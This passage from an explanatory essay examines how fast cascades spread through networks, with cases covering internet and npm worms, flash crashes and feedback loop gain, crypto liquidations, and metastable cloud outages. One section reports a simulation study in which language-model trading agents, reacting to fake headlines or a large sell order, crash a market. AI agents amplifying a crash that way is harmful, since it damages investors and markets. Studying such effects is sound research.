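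Slammer's traffic alone knocked out cash machines and led to cancelled flights, though the worm did not destroy any data. Within an hour many sites had blocked the type of packet it used, which was easy because little else used that channel. According to the same team's journal article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the blocking relieved the network but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm.

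### The fastest possible spread

A Slammer probe could cross the internet in a tenth of a second, but by the figures in the table, the worm sent 57,000 probes for each victim it found. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) examines how quickly a worm could spread if it started with a list of vulnerable machines and did not have to search. The researchers simulated a single-packet worm like Slammer, basing latencies on 182 million round trips between 22 measuring stations and more than a million destinations. The simulated worm reached 95% of one million machines in 510 milliseconds and 99% in 1.2 seconds. Two years earlier, three of the researchers had estimated that infecting the same number of machines would take less than 30 seconds, assuming seven steps of three seconds each.

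The new result is so much lower because the steps are fewer and shorter. With a large enough R, two steps are enough for a million machines, and the total comes to

total time = sending time + 2 × one-way latency

The average latency was 103 milliseconds, so two hops account for 206 of the 510 milliseconds. The rest is sending time and delay on slower-than-average routes. The last few per cent of machines take longest because some parts of the internet have poor connections.

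Setting up a connection first triples the latency of each step. In the simulation, it then took 1.3 seconds to reach 95% of the machines and 3.3 seconds to reach 99%. With or without the connection setup, the spread would be over before a person could react.

In *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, Nicol (2006) showed that a flash worm could spread in less than half a second. He made the simulated worm nearly twice as fast for a million machines by scheduling deliveries according to bandwidth and latency. On a smaller network of 2,500 machines, where he knew the latency between every pair, the worm became five times as fast. Nicol also pointed out that the original half-second result depends heavily on finding machines with fast connections. The first machine needs 750 megabits a second, which was unusual in 2004, and the machines that pass the worm on need fast connections too.

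The other assumptions are just as demanding: every machine on the list must have the same flaw, the list must be correct, and no defence may intervene. Nobody had reported a worm of this kind in the wild when Staniford and colleagues wrote. The 510 milliseconds is an estimate of how fast such a cascade could be if nothing went wrong, and many things could go wrong in a real one.

But machines that communicate every day already meet the hardest requirement, a list of machines to contact. An effect that spreads along their existing links does not have to search for targets, so in this respect it is more like the simulated worm than like Slammer.

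The comparison also shows that latency often explains little of a cascade's speed. Slammer took about 8.5 seconds to get from one victim to the next, and the packet's journey was little more than 1% of that, so halving every latency on the internet would hardly have changed its progress. Bandwidth made it faster than Code Red, and a list of addresses would have cut the time it took to spread from minutes to less than a second. Latency takes up a large share of the time only when a cascade has plenty of bandwidth, a high reproduction number and no need to search for victims.

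### What slows a real spread

Patching and diversity both reduce the share of machines vulnerable to an effect. How much this helps depends on how the effect spreads. A worm that searches at random takes longer to find vulnerable machines when there are fewer of them. If only 20,000 machines had run the flawed database software instead of 75,000, Slammer's K would have been a little over a quarter as large, and Moore and colleagues expect it would still have infected them all in under an hour.

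An effect that passes along only a limited number of contacts can die out. The faulty message in the mail-forwarding example had a reproduction number of three. If the owners repair more than two-thirds of the copies of the program, that number falls below one and the cascade stops by itself.

Patching is harder during an outbreak than before one. Restarting a server removed the Code Red worm but did not fix the flaw it exploited. On 19 July 2001, so many infected machines were sending probes that the worm infected many servers while their administrators were installing the patch.

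Errors in the address list do the most damage to long chains. If a share s of the machines on the list turn out not to be vulnerable, the effect gets through n steps in a row with probability

(1 − s)^n

With a fifth of the entries wrong, a machine two steps from the start has a 64% chance of being affected. After twenty steps the chance is about 1%. In the 2004 analysis, a spread in which each machine contacts two others needs about twenty steps to reach a million machines, so it fails almost completely at this error rate. The two-step version loses little. Dead ends matter less where several independent paths lead to the same machine. The chances multiply in the same way along any chain in which each link might fail, so a cascade that must pass through a long series of dissimilar systems is much less likely to reach the end than one that passes through a few.

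Firewalls also invalidate the assumption that every machine can reach every other. They divide the network into compartments, and the effect can spread only into those it has a way into. Staniford and colleagues excluded machines behind firewalls from their Code Red model, so their curve describes only servers reachable from the open internet.

Congestion slowed Slammer, but it would not protect against a cascade that wastes no messages. Slammer's traffic peaked at 165 gigabits a second. To reach more than ten times as many machines, the simulated worm would need only around 10 gigabits a second, which the internet of 2004 could have carried easily.

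The record is also biased towards growth, because people study the worms that became large. Moore and colleagues' Code Red paper lists several worms from between 1988 and 2001 that spread only to a limited extent, and the first version of Code Red would probably be forgotten if the second had not followed it. The second premise therefore holds for some effects on some networks. For it to hold, there must be enough similar machines, and each newly affected machine must reach unaffected ones.

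### Worms in software packages

Code Red and Slammer spread without any help from people, but a series of worms that began in September 2025 depends on what software developers do. These worms spread through npm, a registry from which JavaScript programmers download reusable packages of code. The first, Shai-Hulud, steals a developer's credentials when the developer installs an infected package (Krebs on Security, 2025). If the worm finds a credential that permits publishing, it releases infected versions of the developer's other packages, then has to wait until someone installs one of them.

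The first wave spread slowly. Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack* reports the security firm ReversingLabs' view that the first infected package came out at 17:58 UTC on 14 September. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces the campaign to a different package, so the starting time is open to dispute. Krebs on Security reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September. Growth from one package to 187 in about two days is between seven and eight doublings, or about one every six hours. A second wave in November reached 796 packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025).

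An average like this hides long waits and short bursts. On 11 May 2026 attackers got into the release system of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports that their code lay dormant for eight hours, until a maintainer approved an ordinary change, which started the release process. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that 84 malicious versions of 42 packages then appeared in six minutes. The wait for the maintainer's approval took up nearly 99% of the time. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* reports that eight days later, in the same campaign, attackers published 639 versions of 323 packages within an hour. The S-shaped logistic curve does not fit this pattern, because the number of infected packages stays flat while the worm is dormant and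 jumps when it obtains a credential.

The case with the most precisely recorded timing is ChainDrop, a worm descended from Shai-Hulud that struck on 4 August 2026. The first malicious release came at 09:35 UTC, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks. Within two hours, the worm had reached packages belonging to unrelated companies such as Deliveroo, according to The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate*. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours. BTW Media reports that the burst of releases ended at 13:20.

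ChainDrop spread from one package to 444 in three and three-quarter hours, doubling every 26 minutes on average, about the same as Code Red. Researchers disagree about the total. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* cites a count of 868 by the security firm Aikido, but even if all of those packages were infected in the same period, the average doubling time would only drop to 23 minutes.

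The resemblance to Code Red is superficial, however, because packages are not machines, and the worm can use one stolen credential to infect dozens of packages at once. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 453 code repositories that matched the worm's pattern for leaking stolen data, and they belonged to only five accounts. A few successful steps may account for most of the total.

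ChainDrop spread at a modest pace because suitable credentials were scarce. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* explains that the worm could spread only from a computer holding a credential that allowed publishing without a second login check. The wait for someone to install a package added little delay. Programmers and their automated systems download keyv, the package where the worm started, around 150 million times a week, or about 250 times a second, so the next installation comes soon even if most of those downloads fetch an older version. Like ChainDrop, Slammer was delayed by the search for its next victim, although that search took seconds.

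People can also make the wait longer on purpose. Elastic Security Labs advises developers to wait a while before installing new releases, which adds the same delay to every step. If everyone had waited a day, the version of keyv published at 09:35 on 4 August would not have reached anybody until the following morning. By then, Microsoft had published its analysis of the worm, at 23:46 on 4 August.

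## How trading programs amplify one another's actions

Trading programs affect one another through prices, not by copying themselves onto new machines as a worm does. Each program responds to price changes caused by the others' orders, and its own orders then change prices again. The second premise requires an effect to grow as it passes on, which here means a loop gain above one, so that each price change triggers orders that cause a larger one.

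### What loop gain does to a price

Suppose a share price falls by 1 cent and trading programs respond by selling. With a loop gain of 1.2, their selling lowers the price by another 1.2 cents, which prompts more selling and a further fall of 1.44 cents. With a gain of 0.8, the selling lowers the price by 0.8 cents, then by 0.64 cents.

| Pass | Further fall, gain 1.2 | Further fall, gain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
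| Start | 1.00 cent | 1.00 cent |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 0.11 |
| Total fall after ten passes | 32 cents | 4.6 cents |

The loop with a gain of 0.8 dies away, but by then it has turned a slip of 1 cent into a fall of nearly 5. For any gain below one, the total settles at

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − loop gain)

A gain of 0.5 doubles the first fall, and a gain of 0.95 multiplies it by twenty. A price can therefore fall a long way without runaway growth if the first shock is large or the gain is close to one.

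The price after the ten passes is the same however long each one takes. They take a tenth of a second at ten milliseconds each, or ten minutes at a minute each. A faster loop makes a disturbance grow faster when the gain is above one and die away sooner when it is below one.

This is only true if the gain does not depend on speed, and in a market it may. Investors who would buy at a lower price dampen the loop, but many of them are people or slow programs. Some of these slower investors will buy during a pass that takes a minute, but none will during a pass that takes ten milliseconds, so the gain is higher in the faster loop.

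### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in value. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited version of their summary, which gives the times of the main events to the second.

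The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Standing orders to buy E-Minis had already shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and it sold all 75,000 contracts in about twenty minutes. When the same company had made a sale of this size before, it had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

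Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 from 2:41 through 2:44. The E-Mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Other firms bought the cheaper futures and sold the corresponding shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

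In the 1-cent example, the loop runs through price, because programs sell when the price falls. The mutual fund's program added a second loop, which ran through trading volume. High-frequency traders bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts in the same four minutes, and the program sold faster because its rate depended on volume. This loop grows on its own only if each contract the program sells leads to more than eleven trades, because the program's rate was 9% of volume, and 9% of eleven is about one. The contracts may have changed hands that often just before the low. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. However, the program measured volume over a whole minute, which would have weakened its response to such a short burst.

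In those fifteen seconds the price dropped another 1.7%, about nine times as fast as in the four minutes from 2:41. A loop gain above one makes a fall accelerate like this, but so does a shortage of buyers, because sellers then use up the best bids and have to accept lower ones. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Selling a third of the contracts that high-frequency traders had recently held would have used up all those orders.

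The E-Mini had now fallen 5.1% since the program started, according to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. None of the market-wide halts then in force took effect. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the safeguard is meant for stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a set level and can set one another off. It pauses trading when such a chain would move the E-Mini by more than six index points, about 0.6% at that day's low. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction.

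During the five-second pause, selling pressure eased and buying interest increased. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop. We cannot be sure from a single event that the price would have kept falling without the pause. But the mutual fund's program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in the six minutes after the low, more than it had sold on the way down, and the price still rose because buyers had returned.

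The E-Mini took thirteen minutes to fall 5% in the crash, which is slow compared with the speed of the programs involved. If one pass through a feedback loop takes ten milliseconds, a gain of 1.2 per pass multiplies a disturbance about eighty million times in one second. The gain of the fastest loops must therefore have been below one, or barely above it, for nearly all of the thirteen minutes.

Individual shares had a second crisis as the futures began to recover. At about 2:45, the trading programs of many firms that normally stand ready to buy stopped, as they were set to do when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much they had already lost and whether the exchanges might cancel trades. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares. Others withdrew completely.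 Sell orders were then matched with placeholder offers to buy that nobody had expected to use, some of them at a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and after the market closed the exchanges cancelled the trades made at those extreme prices.

Each firm's automatic stop was a sensible precaution for that firm, but so many firms stopped at once that the market lost the buyers who would have dampened the loop. The five-second pause in the E-Mini halted buyers and sellers together, so it did not remove buyers while selling continued.

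### Did high-frequency traders cause the crash?

Kirilenko and colleagues used exchange records that identify the account behind every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They classed sixteen of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on how those accounts had traded on the three days before the crash. In the 2014 version of their paper, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

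Some of the evidence for this contribution comes from ordinary days. From 3 to 5 May, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of the selling that filled standing buy orders, but 55% in the last 100 contracts before the price fell. They were good at selling just before a fall, and by filling the last of the buy orders they made the price fall sooner. The pattern on 6 May was similar.

In the version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2016, Kirilenko and colleagues addressed a narrower question, whether these traders behaved differently during the crash. They compared second-by-second changes in the traders' holdings with changes in the price, and found no significant difference between the fall and the days before it. The sixteen accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, so they would not have absorbed an order of 75,000. A larger group of slower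 intermediaries did change its behaviour.

High-frequency traders could have amplified the fall without changing their behaviour, because loop gain depends on the whole market. The same reaction to a falling price may do little when there are billions of dollars in buy orders, but may amplify the fall when there are only $58 million. However, high-frequency traders are unlikely to have been the main source of the selling. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were building up or reducing lasting positions sold more than 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000. That gap of about 30,000 is much larger than the 2,000 contracts that high-frequency traders sold.

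The role of the mutual fund's order is also disputed. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) summarises the objections of Nanex, a market data company. Nanex found that the program had waited for buyers to accept its price instead of taking whatever they offered, and that most of its sales came after prices hit their low. It blamed a flood of quotes and delays in the data feeds, which it believed had created a separate feedback loop. The regulators did not think that data delays were the main cause. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. If that is right, the program did push the price down, though perhaps less than its size suggests.

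### Crashes that last less than 1.5 seconds

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, looked for much shorter events. They counted 18,520 crashes and upward spikes in US share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, an average of about fourteen per trading day. In each one, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in total within 1.5 seconds.

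Johnson and colleagues claim that at timescales shorter than human reaction time, the market abruptly enters a separate regime in which only machines set prices. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, describes the main evidence. The sizes of events longer than a second fit a power law, meaning that events become rarer at a steady rate as their size increases. Once shorter events are included, the sizes quickly stop fitting it. In the University of Miami's press release *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson attributes this to programs becoming more likely to adopt the same behaviour at these speeds and forming a "cyber mob" that attacks one part of the market.

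Golub and colleagues give a much more ordinary explanation. US rules normally prevent an exchange from filling an order while another exchange displays a better price. Traders can get around this with an *intermarket sweep order* if they also send orders to take the best offers displayed on other exchanges. The rules protect only the single best offer on each exchange, so a large sweep order can work through one exchange's offers at worse and worse prices while better ones remain on another.

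They examined 5,140 of these events, from the four most volatile months of the period. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds and consisted of 19 trades. By their classification, sweep orders started 68% of the events and the automatic routing of orders between exchanges started another 5%. The remaining 28% fitted neither category. In October 2008, for example, the price of Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. Of the 58 trades in that fall, the last 57 carried the mark of a sweep order.

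If Golub and colleagues are right, most of the 18,520 events may not have been cascades, because a single large sweep order can move a price ten times in a row without any other program reacting. Johnson and colleagues' argument against market rules as the cause does not rule out sweep orders. They considered market rules unlikely because a faulty rule about falling prices would produce only crashes, and spikes were about as common as crashes. Sweep orders could produce both, since they work the same way for buying and selling. They also finish in less than a second, so the change in event sizes that Johnson and colleagues cite at that timescale could occur even if no programs were crowding together.

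The classification by Golub and colleagues also does not show whether the events involved feedback between programs. It depends on how the trades were marked, and the public records they used do not name the traders. Several programs reacting to one another with sweep orders would look the same as one program sending a single large order. The records also give times only to within 25 milliseconds, long enough for a second program to see a trade and respond. These events are too fast for people to stop, but nobody has shown how many of them involved feedback.

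### The forced sales of 10 October 2025

Feedback is easier to trace in cryptocurrency markets because some exchanges publish every trade and the rules for forced sales are public. Traders there often hold positions many times larger than the money they put up. If a trader puts $10 behind a $100 position, a 10% fall wipes out the stake, so the exchange's software closes the position before the loss gets that far. The software does this by selling, which lowers the price, possibly to the level at which it has to close another trader's position, without anyone needing to make a decision.

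On 10 October 2025 a surprise announcement of US tariffs on Chinese imports set off the largest such episode on record. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, reconstructed what happened on one exchange, Hyperliquid, and measured the strength of the feedback. In the terms used here, the formula is

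loop gain = price fall per dollar of forced sales × dollars of forced sales per unit of price fall

The gain was highest between 20:50 and 21:20 UTC, when $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33% and a further fall of that size triggered about $20 million of forced sales. That is a gain of 0.2, well below the level at which the selling would have sustained itself.

The forced sales were nevertheless concentrated in a short period. Of the $733 million that reached Hyperliquid's market after 20:50, 88% came within thirty minutes. In the worst minute, 21:19, the software closed $641 million of positions. A reserve fund run by the exchange absorbed $576 million of these directly, and only $64 million reached the market. Hyperliquid also forcibly closed positions on the winning side to cover the losers' debts. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts these closures at $2.047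 billion and finds them concentrated between 21:16 and 21:21. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) counts about $2.103 billion of liquidations between 21:16 and 21:27, in sixteen rounds. The studies count different things, so their totals cannot be added together.

With a gain of 0.2, only about a fifth of the forced sales resulted from earlier forced sales on the same exchange. The rest resulted from price falls with other causes, such as the tariff news. On these figures, the episode was closer to many machines failing from a shared cause than to a growing cascade. It happened too fast for most people to react, mainly because the first shock was large and many positions were exposed to it.

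The feedback also weakened because few positions were left to close. After 22:10, each dollar of forced selling moved the price about seventy times as much as it had between 20:50 and 21:20, because so few buyers were left. But the same fall in price now triggered less than a four-hundredth as much forced selling, so the gain dropped to 0.03. A worm similarly slows down once most vulnerable machines are infected.

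Garcia Seuma checks the result with a second, less convincing calculation. It treats all $644 million sold in the first half-hour as the initial shock and everything sold later as the response, which gives a gain of 0.12. But automatic sales can trigger one another within seconds, so much of the response may have happened in that first half-hour. The first calculation avoids this problem, although it uses averages over periods in which the price moved by several per cent. *Autodeleveraging* (2025), another reconstruction of the same event, notes that the public data omit some of the exchange's internal accounting and timing.

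A bigger limitation is that the measurement covers only one exchange. Prices on different exchanges follow one another closely, so a forced sale on Hyperliquid could lower the price on Binance and trigger sales there, which could in turn lower the price on Hyperliquid. Garcia Seuma says that a gain below one on Hyperliquid does not rule out amplification across the whole market. Hyperliquid's forced sales were only about a tenth of the $19 billion, so the gain for the whole market could have been several times higher. The measurement may also overstate the effect of Hyperliquid's own sales, because selling elsewhere was pushing the price down at the same time. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that Binance has stopped publishing its records of individual liquidations, so public data cannot resolve these uncertainties.

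The reserve fund probably kept the gain down as well, since most of the positions it took over never reached the market. Garcia Seuma predicts a higher gain on exchanges without such a fund. Other researchers could test this prediction if those exchanges released their data.

### Language-model agents that trade

Researchers have little evidence yet on how language-model agents affect markets. *Agentic Trading*, a survey published in May 2026, found no studies of how large numbers of these agents affect a market. It describes flash crashes as "mechanistically plausible", for example if agents with similar holdings all sell when the price reaches a certain level.

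In September 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested this in a simulated market, using agents that ran on one of three models: DeepSeek, Gemini or Luna. Some tests used fake headlines, which hardly moved the price when there were no agents. With 100 agents, a fake headline rarely caused a crash. With 300 it always did, even though those agents together held only three-quarters as many shares as a large sell order that the same market could absorb.

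How the agents reacted depended on the story and the model. A fake press release about the company Emulex led 200 agents to crash the market in 92% of runs, whichever model they used. After a fake tweet from the Associated Press, 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents crashed it every time, but Luna's agents held on to their shares and the tweet had no effect. All of the agents read the same false story, so these crashes alone do not show that the agents were amplifying one another's actions.

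Another test came closer to feedback. The researchers used a large sell order instead of fake news, and the order lowered the price by 2.6% when no agents were present. DeepSeek's agents sold once they were making a loss, which pushed the price down further. The order led to a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 of these agents and in 94% with 300. Gemini's agents bought some of the shares as the price fell, which should have dampened the loop, but there was still a crash in 58% of runs with 600 agents and in 92% with 800. More agents probably raise the loop gain just as more leveraged positions do, because the same fall in price triggers more selling.

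The thresholds of 300 or 800 agents apply only to this simulated market, while real markets mix models, people and ordinary programs. That mixture could help, since agents that hold or buy offset some of those that sell. Language-model agents also need seconds for each pass, which gives slower buyers more time to arrive than they had between two trades in 2010. But the ordinary programs that react to the agents' orders would still take only milliseconds. In the simulation, giving the agents both a faster way to react and hard limits on their trading prevented the crashes they would otherwise have caused or made worse.

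## How faults spread through shared computing and communication networks

Faults in cloud services and communication networks can spread as widely as a worm or a selling spiral, even without an attacker or a market. An operator's own software can send a faulty instruction to every machine at once. Working machines can also fail when they take over the load of failed ones or receive the same requests again and again. Five large failures in 2025 and 2026 involved one or both of these mechanisms, or a similar one in a power grid.

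### A faulty instruction copied to every machine

Software that distributes settings across a network has everything the simulated flash worm needed: a complete and correct list of targets, fast connections and no firewall in the way. Unlike the worm, it is also authorized to change the machines it reaches. If a central database sends a record directly to every region, the record reaches them all in a single step.

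Google's cloud service failed in this way on 12 June 2025. According to Google's incident report, the fault lay in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to its cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May Google had added code for a new kind of quota check. It released the code region by region, but the new code never ran during the release because no policy yet called for it. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, Google entered a policy with blank fields into the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, then restarted and crashed again.

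No crashed server had brought down another, and switching off one region beforehand would not have saved any of the others. This part of the failure therefore had a shared cause and was not a cascade. That is awkward for the argument from speed, whose second premise requires an effect to grow as it passes on. This fault reached every region directly from one source, so it didn't need to grow.

Google's engineers responded about as quickly as anyone could hope. They were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. Within 40 minutes they had used a switch, built in advance, to turn off the faulty part of the code everywhere, but the fault had been everywhere for nearly all of that time.

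Service then began to return in most regions, but in the largest ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google reported that the program lacked randomised back-off, which would have made each copy wait a different length of time before retrying, and longer after each failed attempt. Google's Iowa region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

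### How retries keep an overload going

A program that gets no answer usually tries again. This works well when a single message goes missing, but if the server is overloaded, each retry adds to the load that made the request fail. The result can be a metastable failure, a term introduced in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021). A trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone.

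Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and its users send 700. A user's program waits one second for an answer, then gives up and tries again, up to three more times. The server handles requests in the order they arrive and cannot detect which programs have given up.

Now a fault stops the server for ten seconds. Within three seconds, new requests are arriving alongside retries of earlier ones, so the server receives 2,800 attempts a second instead of 700. When it starts working again, nearly 24,000 attempts are waiting. Each one it picks up is more than a second old, so the server works at full capacity on answers nobody is waiting for. Because retries keep arriving almost three times as fast as the server can process them, the overload does not end on its own after the original fault is over.

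| New requests per second | Attempts per second, all succeeding | Attempts per second, all failing | After a ten-second fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 800 | The queue shrinks and the server recovers |
| 700 | 700 | 2,800 | The failure continues |
| 1,100 | 1,100 | 4,400 | The server was already failing |

The server handled 700 requests a second without trouble before the fault. Afterwards, it can recover on its own only if the rate drops below 250, because each failing request results in four attempts. Bronson and colleagues call the range between these two rates vulnerable. A system in this range looks healthy and may run for months before anything disturbs it.

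Each pass through the loop takes one second here because the programs wait that long before retrying. The server receives at most four attempts per request, which limits growth in a way that does not apply to a worm. The limit is much higher when programs depend on one another in a chain. If there are three programs between the user and the database, and each makes four attempts, one click can produce 64 requests to the database.

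Retries sustain the loop only because failed attempts use up the server's time. If the server could turn away excess requests without spending any time on them and answer the rest in time, it would still complete 1,000 a second, more than the 700 new ones, and the backlog would clear. Bronson and colleagues regard the loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause of a metastable failure, because removing one trigger leaves the system exposed to others.

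Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, mostly by reading public incident reports. Retries kept more than half of these failures going. The researchers also judged that at least four of fifteen major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable. The 22 cases cannot show how common metastable failures are among all failures, because the researchers were looking for them, and companies publish reports mainly on outages that customers noticed.

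### Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025

Amazon's outage in October 2025 outlasted its trigger by many hours, according to the company's summary. The trigger was a fault in the system that maintains the addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services rely. Several copies of a program update these addresses so that updates continue if one copy fails. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, one copy running unusually late overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one, just as another copy was deleting old sets. This left the database without any address in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. Its servers still worked, but programs trying to open new connections could not find them.

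Engineers had traced the problem to the address record by 12:38 a.m. and had restored it by 2:25 a.m. If the empty record had been the only problem, the outage would have ended minutes later, once other machines had discarded their stored copies of it.

But EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, could not recover. Its management software keeps a lease, a registration that expires unless renewed, on each physical server it controls. The software could not renew leases while the database was unavailable, so when the database returned it had to renew a huge number at once. This took so long that leases expired before the software had finished with them, and it had to queue them again. Like the server in the example, it was doing work that was out of date by the time it finished. Amazon called this "congestive collapse" and reported that its engineers had no established procedure for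 it. At 4:14 a.m. the engineers began to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines involved, and by 5:28 a.m. the leases had been restored.

New virtual machines still had trouble connecting to the network for hours because another program had to work through a backlog of delayed settings. EC2 fully recovered at 1:50 p.m., fourteen hours after the outage began. Only about three of those hours closely fit the metastable pattern. Much of the rest was spent clearing an ordinary backlog, which shrinks on its own, though slowly.

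### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

Microsoft's outage began in a networking gateway, a group of servers that pass requests to services such as Exchange Online, its email system. According to the company's preliminary account, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Microsoft had released a fix in July containing a defect that, under certain loads, made parts of a program block one another until the server stopped responding. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026), Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said the company's tests had missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and focused on machines with fewer processor cores, which the defect affected less.

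Two other changes exposed the defect. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that at 1:07 UTC on 12 November an automatic system moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before. The gateway ran in this state for fifteen hours, until servers began to fail at 16:20 UTC as American traffic approached its daily peak.

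Microsoft's traffic system then sent the failed servers' requests to the ones still working. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) notes that this mechanism normally keeps services available but in this case made matters worse. If total traffic stays the same and the remaining servers share it evenly, the load on each is

load per server = normal load ÷ (1 − share of servers out of service)

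With 14% of servers missing, each remaining server carries 16% more load than normal. With half missing, each carries twice its normal load, and with 80% missing, five times. If 100 servers each fail at one and a half times their normal load, the group can lose 33 and keep working, but the 34th failure pushes the rest past that limit and they all fail.

The real collapse was more gradual. IBTimes UK reports that more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive in less than two hours, although El Cronista, drawing on Microsoft's final report, applies that percentage to North America only. The servers probably failed at different loads, since the newer ones were more susceptible. Two hours is very slow compared with the milliseconds it takes to redirect a request. Most of the time in each step of the cascade passed while stuck requests accumulated on a server until it failed.

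The failure should also have stayed in one part of the network. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that a separate containment mechanism failed and that redirecting traffic to healthy servers around the world spread the problem.

Microsoft did not establish until 19:20 UTC that the overload came from missing servers rather than a surge in traffic, which would have looked much the same. By then the collapse had been nearly complete for at least an hour. Engineers next suspected the component that checks whether servers are healthy, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft gives initial explanation for outage*, and an alternative check brought some servers back.

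Recovery took most of a day. Servers that came back online faced a backlog of requests and stopped responding again. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier, so each server had to be taken out of service, restarted, patched, restarted again and returned to the group. The first such repair took effect on part of the gateway at 7:20 UTC on 13 November, and the active disruption ended at 16:10. This resembles a metastable failure but is not a clean example, because the servers that failed again still had the defect. The published accounts do not show how many would have survived the backlog without it.

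### The US air traffic network, 13 November 2026

A day after Microsoft's failure began, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States. Its controllers rely on a network that carries their radio conversations with pilots and radar data on aircraft positions. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, was replacing copper lines with fibre.

Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) describes the account FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress. An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a new device at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the fibre line that kept the device from configuring itself properly, and forced the installation through. This set off what Bedford called a "firestorm" of signals over the copper backup line.

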